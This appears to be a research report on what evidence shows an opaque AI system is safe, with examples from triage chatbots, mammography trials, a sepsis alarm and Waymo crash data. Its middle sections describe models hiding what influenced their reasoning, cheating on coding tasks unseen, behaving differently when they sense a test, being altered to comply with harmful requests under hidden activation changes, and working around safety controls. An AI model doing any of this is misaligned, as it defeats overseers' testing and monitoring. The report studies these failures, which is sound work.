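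Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear where the model selects its answer, but they don't claim to have found the cause. When they altered features linked to the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed. The clearest practical lesson, from the behavioural part of the study, is that a hospital should test the triage chatbot in the format that patients will use. If the chatbot will talk to patients in ordinary sentences, a multiple-choice exam may understate or overstate its ability.

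### Why inspection cannot carry a guarantee alone

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability research is unlikely to produce highly reliable evidence that an advanced model is safe. One reason is that interpretability tools leave part of each computation unexplained. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several, partly because behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses.

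Nanda's team had already reported in March 2025 that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations at detecting harmful requests when the requests were of an unfamiliar kind. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result favours a simpler tool for inspecting a model's internals, so it is not a case against internal inspection in general.

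Metzger and colleagues point out that in medicine, doctors have to name the features an autoencoder finds, and they may disagree. One might label a feature "heart attack" and another "unstable angina", a different heart condition. Metzger and colleagues recommend autoencoders for auditing a model and generating ideas about how it might fail, but not for clinical validation, because sensible-looking features do not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks.

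Inspection can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough on its own, provided it fails in different cases from behavioural tests. For example, a probe might detect relevant information even when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well. Suppose tests miss 10% of serious faults and inspection misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss only 2% of faults. But if inspection misses every fault that the tests miss, it adds nothing, and 10% of faults still go undetected.

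The true figure probably lies between these, since the two methods share a weakness. Testers who have not thought of a kind of lie will not write a test for it or collect examples of it to train a probe. In the experiments with trained liars, for example, the probes trained on lies told on instruction did far worse on other lies.

Measuring the overlap would require a collection of known faults. By the rule of three, to show that a probe misses fewer than 1% of lies of the relevant kind, researchers would need it to catch all of about 300 independent examples. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because to label a statement as a lie, researchers must already be able to show that the model believes otherwise. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method can reveal, while a guarantee would also have to cover lies that no method has yet revealed.

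## Experiments on models' explanations and on their conduct under test

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the answer. If chains of thought were faithful, people could check a model's reasoning by reading it, without tracing activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, but the researchers had asked for it after the model answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so there is more reason to hope that it is faithful.

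### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful from its outputs alone, by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, then counted how often a model that had used a hint said so in its chain of thought. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater detail did not indicate faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly.

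Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The five kinds of written hint were influential in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

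That figure depends heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. Young used two judges. The first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second was a program that counted any reasoning containing certain phrases, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table shows the share of influential hints that each judge counted as acknowledged, for six of the 12 models.

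| Model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with one judge and seventh with the other. The judges disagreed most about whether models acknowledged the professor, which one found in 97.3% of cases and the other in 53.9%. Apparently, models almost always mentioned the professor but often gave a different reason for their answer. Because scores depend on how acknowledgement is judged, DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% is not evidence of progress. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

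How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, they acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. The triage chatbot is more likely to encounter social pressure than a stolen answer key. For example, a patient might write that a relative who is a nurse thinks their symptoms are only heartburn.

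A patient would usually see the chatbot's reply but not its chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mention of the hint, but a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a hospital that wants to know what influenced the chatbot needs access to the full chain of thought.

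Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments cannot be what settled the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

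### Tasks that require written reasoning

Most of the questions in these tests are easy enough for a model to answer without writing anything first. Its chain of thought may then only justify an answer it has already reached. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several competing laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore distinguishes two reasons why a model might reason in writing. The model may tend to do so, a tendency that further training could remove, or it may be unable to do the task any other way.

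The second reason is that a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence while computing one token. Information passes through its layers in order and can't return to an earlier layer, so the number of layers sets the limit. To continue a longer calculation, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer as part of the text. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought.

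*The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary for Massachusetts General Hospital, applies the distinction to medicine. A model may have to work through a mysterious illness in writing, but it can recognise an obvious abnormality on an X-ray without doing so, and its explanation of the X-ray is then much less dependable.

Korbak and colleagues caution that a chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of a model's reasoning, or that the model might use words in a way people do not understand. They add that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that newer kinds of model may be able to reason at length without writing. They recommend having an automated monitor read chains of thought as an additional layer of safety, but say that when a task does not require written reasoning, a monitor that finds nothing wrong is not strong evidence of safety.

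Scott Emmons and colleagues tested models on tasks they could not do without writing out their reasoning, and monitors detected the reasoning they were looking for almost perfectly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, got a less reassuring result on a task close to the triage chatbot's. They gave models a patient's details and laboratory results and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. To test whether a detail such as the patient's sex mattered, they removed the sentence that stated it and compared the results over at least 1,000 chains of thought.

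If a is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and b is the share without it, then the detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses:

(a − b) / a

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, sex influenced at least 20% of its correct diagnoses. A faithful model should mention the influence at least that often. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the reasoning could not be justifying an answer the model had already reached.

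In Qwen3-8B, a small model, sex influenced at least 19% of these correct diagnoses on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. Sex can be a legitimate clue to thyroid disease, so the diagnoses were not necessarily biased. But a chain of thought could omit an illegitimate influence in the same way.

The model may have needed to write to interpret the laboratory results, and only taken the patient's sex into account at the end. The researchers tested this by letting the model reason without knowing the patient's sex, then adding this information once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have acted earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning.

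Bürger and colleagues studied models with at most 31 billion parameters. They still expect written reasoning to reveal behaviour that requires many consecutive reasoning steps, so their result matters most for influences that don't, which may include many kinds of bias. They found the influence of sex by changing the input and counting the outputs, a behavioural test that detected what reading the model's reasoning would have missed.

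### Whether written reasoning will stay readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether people can understand a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a language model score both properties from 0 to 4. Before further training, GPT-OSS-120B's combined score on graduate-level science questions was 3.79. Training that rewarded shorter reasoning, which takes less compute, lowered the score to 3.48. Additional training designed to make the reasoning more informative about the answer recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

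They also tried this additional training on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. The share of cheating that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating.

Reports on the most capable models suggest that their reasoning is getting harder to read. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic calls its reasoning text somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

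### Telling a test from real use

If written reasoning cannot replace a trace, people have to rely more on how a model behaves in tests. This assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A doctor may be more careful during an inspection, and a language model might be too if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to say which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which from real conversations. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 83%, compared with 92% for people. In transcripts where a model carried out tasks with software tools, the best AUROC was 95%.

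Newer models are better at detecting evaluations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because Li and colleagues used different transcripts and chose the best set of questions for each model.

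The measurement has weaknesses that could make models look more or less aware of being tested than they are. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's users write. They also came from several models, and every model that judged the transcripts generally found those from Claude models more like real use, so the test may partly measure writing style. Most importantly, the researchers told the models to look for signs of a test. A model that can spot a test when asked might not consider the possibility while advising a patient.

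### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can use probes to look for signs that a model is aware of being tested, without asking it anything. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts, using 200 of each. The best probe for each model studied had an AUROC above 70%. Probes could partly separate the two kinds of prompt even in base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants, and the separation became considerably clearer after the first stage of that training. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 86% across 35 models with public weights.

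As with probes for truth, finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. In the study of 35 models, adding the signal for "this is a test" to one layer hardly changed the behaviour of three models. The researchers think the intervention has to be stronger and cover more layers. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which altering such signals did change models' safety-related behaviour. So awareness of being tested can affect conduct in at least some models, though the size of the effect in ordinary testing is unclear.

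Developers have begun to report this kind of evidence about their own models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of published notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations. The analysis suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. For Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested.

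Internal inspection can reveal cases in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, which a developer would miss by reading only its outputs and chain of thought. The developer can then decide which test results deserve less weight, but still can't tell how the model would have behaved if it had taken the test for real use. A figure such as 29% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the method raises false alarms.

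### What awareness does to a statistical bound

The rule of three requires tests that represent ordinary use. Suppose the triage chatbot gives no harmful answers in 30,000 tests, which would normally support a bound of one in 10,000. If it recognises 90% of the tests and is always careful when it does, only the other 3,000 show how it treats patients. The correct bound is then one in 1,000, but the testers cannot tell this from the outputs. If it recognises every test, they learn nothing about its ordinary conduct. In the terms of Srivastava's theorem on rare triggers, the trigger is ordinary use, which is almost absent from testing but present in nearly every real conversation.

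More realistic tests might solve this, but more tests of the same kind would not. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced up to nine messages, the transcripts still carried traces of the model that wrote the earlier messages. The triage chatbot's testers have an advantage because they could use patients' real opening messages, which come before any reply. These messages would differ much less from real use than cases that doctors invent for an exam.

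Developers can also monitor a model's conduct while it is in use. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The company says that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases. Such monitoring covers real use, but it counts only the incidents it detects, and it starts after people have begun to rely on the model.

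Evaluation awareness is a much smaller concern for a narrow image classifier. A network trained only to label X-rays has had no training on text about tests or inspections, and nothing in its training would lead it to label an image differently because someone is checking. It may well respond to differences between test images and those in use, as the pneumonia networks did with different hospitals, but that is an ordinary distribution shift, which testers can reduce by collecting images from the place of use. The same is largely true of a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Unless somebody has planted a fault, a clean record on representative images is therefore better evidence for these systems than a similar record is for a chatbot.

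### Models that differ only when researchers intervene

A model could also pass every test and behave the same way in use, yet still be very easy to make harmful. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built such models to find out which kinds of audit would detect the problem.

Researchers started with three small models already trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained an altered version of each to keep refusing in ordinary use but to comply when the researchers made one small, fixed change to the activations of a middle layer. They then compared the altered models with the originals using static audits, which only observe a model, and interventions, which change its activations or weights to see what happens.

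The static audits found no consistent difference. The altered models fulfilled no more of the direct harmful requests than the originals. Specially worded requests meant to get around refusals worked better on one altered model and worse on another. A probe trained on the original models to separate refusals from compliance had an AUROC of about 100% on both versions, so this form of internal inspection gave no sign of a problem in the altered models either.

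The interventions clearly distinguished the original models from their altered versions. The table lists each original model's result first, then its altered version's. In the second row, the researchers searched for a small change to the activations that would produce a harmful answer, without using the change built into the altered models. In the third, they copied activations from each model into the original. The last row shows the number of harmful training steps before a model complied with at least 80% of harmful requests.

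| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests fulfilled | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled after a targeted change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled with copied activations | 0% / 17% | 2% / 55% | 13% / 43% |
| Steps of harmful training needed | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models were not simply fragile. For a given size of change at the layer the researchers had targeted in training, the safety score fell 2.5 to 3.1 times as much in the altered models as in the originals.

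This is strong evidence that two models can give similar results on a behavioural test and a probe and still differ greatly inside. It also shows that auditors need to do more than observe a model's activations. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety auditors have to intervene on the model, which requires the weights or special access from the developer. A hospital that rents the triage chatbot over the internet could not run such an audit.

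The result's importance depends on who can access the model's internals. Anyone can change the activations or weights of a model whose weights are public, but a patient typing into a hosted chatbot can't. Under ordinary use the altered models did refuse, so a statistical bound on their harmful answers to ordinary messages would still have been correct. Text alone still posed some danger. In an experiment on Llama, an automated search for wording that produced harmful answers succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the altered model, compared with 16% for the original.

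The researchers also knew which layer they had altered, while an outside auditor would have to search for it. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. When they applied the same audit to four released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear weakness. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push towards harmful behaviour, compared with 8 after a random push.

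## Clinical trials of opaque systems

Unlike laboratory tests, a randomised trial of a model includes the doctors and patients who will use it. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the system or to ordinary care, then compare how the two groups fare. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If the results differ by more than chance would usually produce, the system is the likely cause. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies to a neural network just as it does to lithium, a drug whose mechanism is not fully understood.

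A trial also shows how people react to the system, such as doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who work with AI, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Anyone who had tested only the model would have expected it to help the doctors far more than it did.

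### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI within a breast screening programme. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to the standard method.

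The software, a neural network called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

The table gives the main results, which Sánchez collects from the trial's separate analyses. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

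| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller increase that was not quite statistically significant, but it reassured the researchers that detection was not declining.

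The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If each of the 175 cancers had been equally likely to occur in either group, the two totals would typically have differed by about 13 (the square root of 175), so chance alone could explain a difference of 11. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was smaller than a limit set in advance. It showed this, but not that AI reduces interval cancers.

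The extra detections are also hard to interpret. Judging from the rates, radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group. If most of these would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers, but even the favourable end of the confidence interval allows only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier may save a life, but some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm and are treated needlessly. Overdiagnosis also raises the measured sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success.

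The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval-cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". An expert panel writes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers detected were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Both arguments are reasonable, but Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

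MASAI therefore gives good grounds for using this software, in this way, in a programme like Sweden's. Screening with the software found more cancers with much less work and no loss of specificity, and nobody had to trace the network's reasoning to learn this. The trial does not show that the software could read mammograms without a radiologist, or that it would work as well for women with symptoms.

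### What weaker designs leave uncertain

The European panel cites two other screening studies, both without random assignment. Cancer detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI, but these results are harder to interpret. In Germany's *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. If they had used it more often on mammograms that already looked suspicious, the AI group would have contained more cancers even if the software had no effect. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them.

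Another approach is to have both radiologists and AI software read every woman's mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. The researchers could count the cancers that only the software had flagged. But they could not compare interval cancers with and without AI, because there was no separate group of women screened without it.

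Studies of stored images are easier still to run. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists who first read them. The study could only simulate replacing the second reader with the software, because no radiologist had seen its advice when deciding whether to recall a woman.

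Random assignment also cannot make up for failing to measure the outcome that matters. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

### High scores on simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has much more striking results, but they come from simulations. It uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and consider their cost. The researchers turned 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The system, or a human doctor, starts with a short summary and has to request every further finding from a separate model, called the gatekeeper, which has the full case.

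The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists. In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports the objection that hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams.

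These scores are strong evidence that the system can reason from findings to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. A patient benefits only if the diagnosis comes in time and leads to better treatment. The gatekeeper also never misremembers a symptom, as a patient might, and the simulation does not include the risk of injury from a biopsy.

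The choice of cases also matters. Medical journals publish puzzling cases because someone eventually found an interesting answer. A set of cases in which every patient has a notable disease would hardly reveal how often a system suspects a disease in people who don't have it. If 10,000 tired people see a doctor and one of them has a particular rare disease, a system that wrongly suspects it in 1% of the others would send about 100 people for unnecessary tests.

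Tests on real records are less artificial. For another study in *Science*, published in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 model 76 emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to hospital admission. According to Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026), o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases at the early stage, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. With 76 cases, the 67% score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not show whether the model's advice would have improved their care. Microsoft has since begun a study of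 MAI-DxO with real patients at the same hospital.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

The triage chatbot would have to rely on what patients choose to tell it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses two 2026 *Nature Medicine* studies of this kind of advice.

In the first trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of common medical situations and asked what they would do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consult either a language model or their usual source, such as a search engine. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the comparison group.

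Ranji attributes the drop partly to users, who left out details or misread the replies, and partly to the models, which sometimes focused too narrowly on a single term or gave different answers for similar symptoms. A woman having a heart attack might tell the chatbot about her nausea but not her aching jaw. A test that uses complete written cases would miss this failure, no matter how many cases it included.

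In the second study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It also did not consistently offer crisis resources to a patient who was considering suicide. The answer format may explain part of the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used cases that appear to come from the same benchmark and found that some models triage quite differently when they answer in their own words.

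Ranji concludes that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. That caution is sensible, though neither study followed people who were ill, and developers have since replaced the models in Bean's study. Newer models may ask better questions. A developer could test one by offering it to a random half of people seeking care, then counting delays in emergency care and needless hospital visits in both groups.

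### Exam questions with missing information

Many medical models are tested on written exams before they reach such a trial. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) checked one of the most widely used, MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. OpenAI's o1 got 63 wrong. The researchers traced each of the 63 to its source question bank and found that 26 (41%) were flawed.

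Fourteen questions lacked a necessary picture. One described a woman with burning behind her breastbone, but the scan that showed the scarring in her lungs was missing. The other 12 questions were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. The corrected version of one, about a baby with a heart murmur, added muscle spasms during a blood-pressure reading, which pointed to one particular genetic disorder.

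Leaving out the 26 questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. The known flaws affect only about 2% of the exam but account for a large share of a strong model's apparent errors. The true number of flawed questions may be higher, because the researchers checked only those that o1 got wrong. A model that chooses the expected answer to a question with a missing scan may have guessed, or the question may have been in its training data. Neither o1 nor a smaller OpenAI model pointed out the flaws, although recognising that a vital test result is missing is part of a clinician's job.

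### A sepsis alarm that failed outside its developer's tests

Hospitals have sometimes adopted models on much less evidence than a trial would provide. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, and hundreds of hospitals used the model.

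In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024, a study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggested why the original had looked better than it was. Its AUROC was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only information from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only information from before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up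 signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which resembles the shortcuts in X-ray models.

Both Michigan studies found the problem by comparing the model's outputs with patients' outcomes, without tracing its computation. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a developer's own figures than against behavioural testing. Hospitals could have run the same comparison before switching the alarm on. The revised version needs its own tests because it is trained separately at each hospital, and its performance may vary between them.

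### Rare harms, small groups and changing software

Even a trial as large as MASAI provides little evidence about rare harms. By the rule of three, a harm that never occurred among the 53,043 women in the AI group could still affect about one woman in 17,700. Harms that also occur without AI are harder to detect. If a system doubled the risk of a fatal mistake from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial with 50,000 people in each group would average ten deaths with the system and five without it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

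Small subgroups raise the same difficulty. Suppose 2% of the women in MASAI had a particular kind of breast tissue. Each arm of the trial would include about 1,060 of them, and radiologists would expect to find only five to seven cancers among them. The software could be considerably worse for these women without anyone noticing.

Trials also take so long that the software may change before they finish. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its interval-cancer results came only in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did not improve on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, the top score decides which mammograms a second radiologist reads, so an update also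 changes which ones are read twice, and the trial did not test that change.

Moving an AI system to a new hospital can affect its performance as much as updating the software. Researchers ran Google's mammography software on incoming cases at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift, meaning that the new data differed from the earlier data, and had to recalibrate the threshold at which the software flags a mammogram. If a hospital had used the threshold from the earlier study, it might have recalled too many women or too few.

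A trial may also end before doctors' own skills change. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a trial that compares doctors with and without AI during the first year of use would not show how much harm a software failure could do in the fifth year.

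### Monitoring after release

The usual reply is that monitoring can cover what trials miss. Konrad and colleagues argue that approval of a system should apply to one particular use, depend on continued monitoring and end if the results become unacceptable. They compare this with how societies authorise surgeons and can withdraw that permission.

The reply is good for rare harms, because a system in wide use soon reaches many more patients than any trial. Monitoring can also reveal a sudden change in the share of patients a system flags, as at the British sites. Monitoring works less well when the harm takes years to appear or when nobody knows what would have happened without the system. Hospitals can partly solve the second problem by introducing a system or an update in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Sánchez mentions such a trial at four stroke centres.

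In a 2024 review cited by Konrad and colleagues, only 9.0% of the public documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. The review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, covered 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023, so 9.0% is about 62 devices.

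For most of the devices, a hospital could not learn from the approval documents whether anyone had planned to check how the device performed after release. This doesn't show that 91% of devices go unmonitored, because the review covered only what the documents contained, and some manufacturers may monitor their devices without describing it there. The rules for approval also did not require a post-release study in every case, and many of the devices are older than today's language models.

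## The road record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis produce the kind of evidence after release that many medical devices lack. Their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The cars of one operator, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, have driven far enough to be compared with human drivers.

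Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove about 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95%.

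### How Waymo builds the comparison

The human crash rates come from police records and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates and leave out freeways. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The human rate of serious crashes varies greatly by location. It is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

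The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. Waymo's crash rate is measured like that of one of these drivers, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

Waymo also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in such crashes, which would be about 74% without the adjustment. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag opened, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

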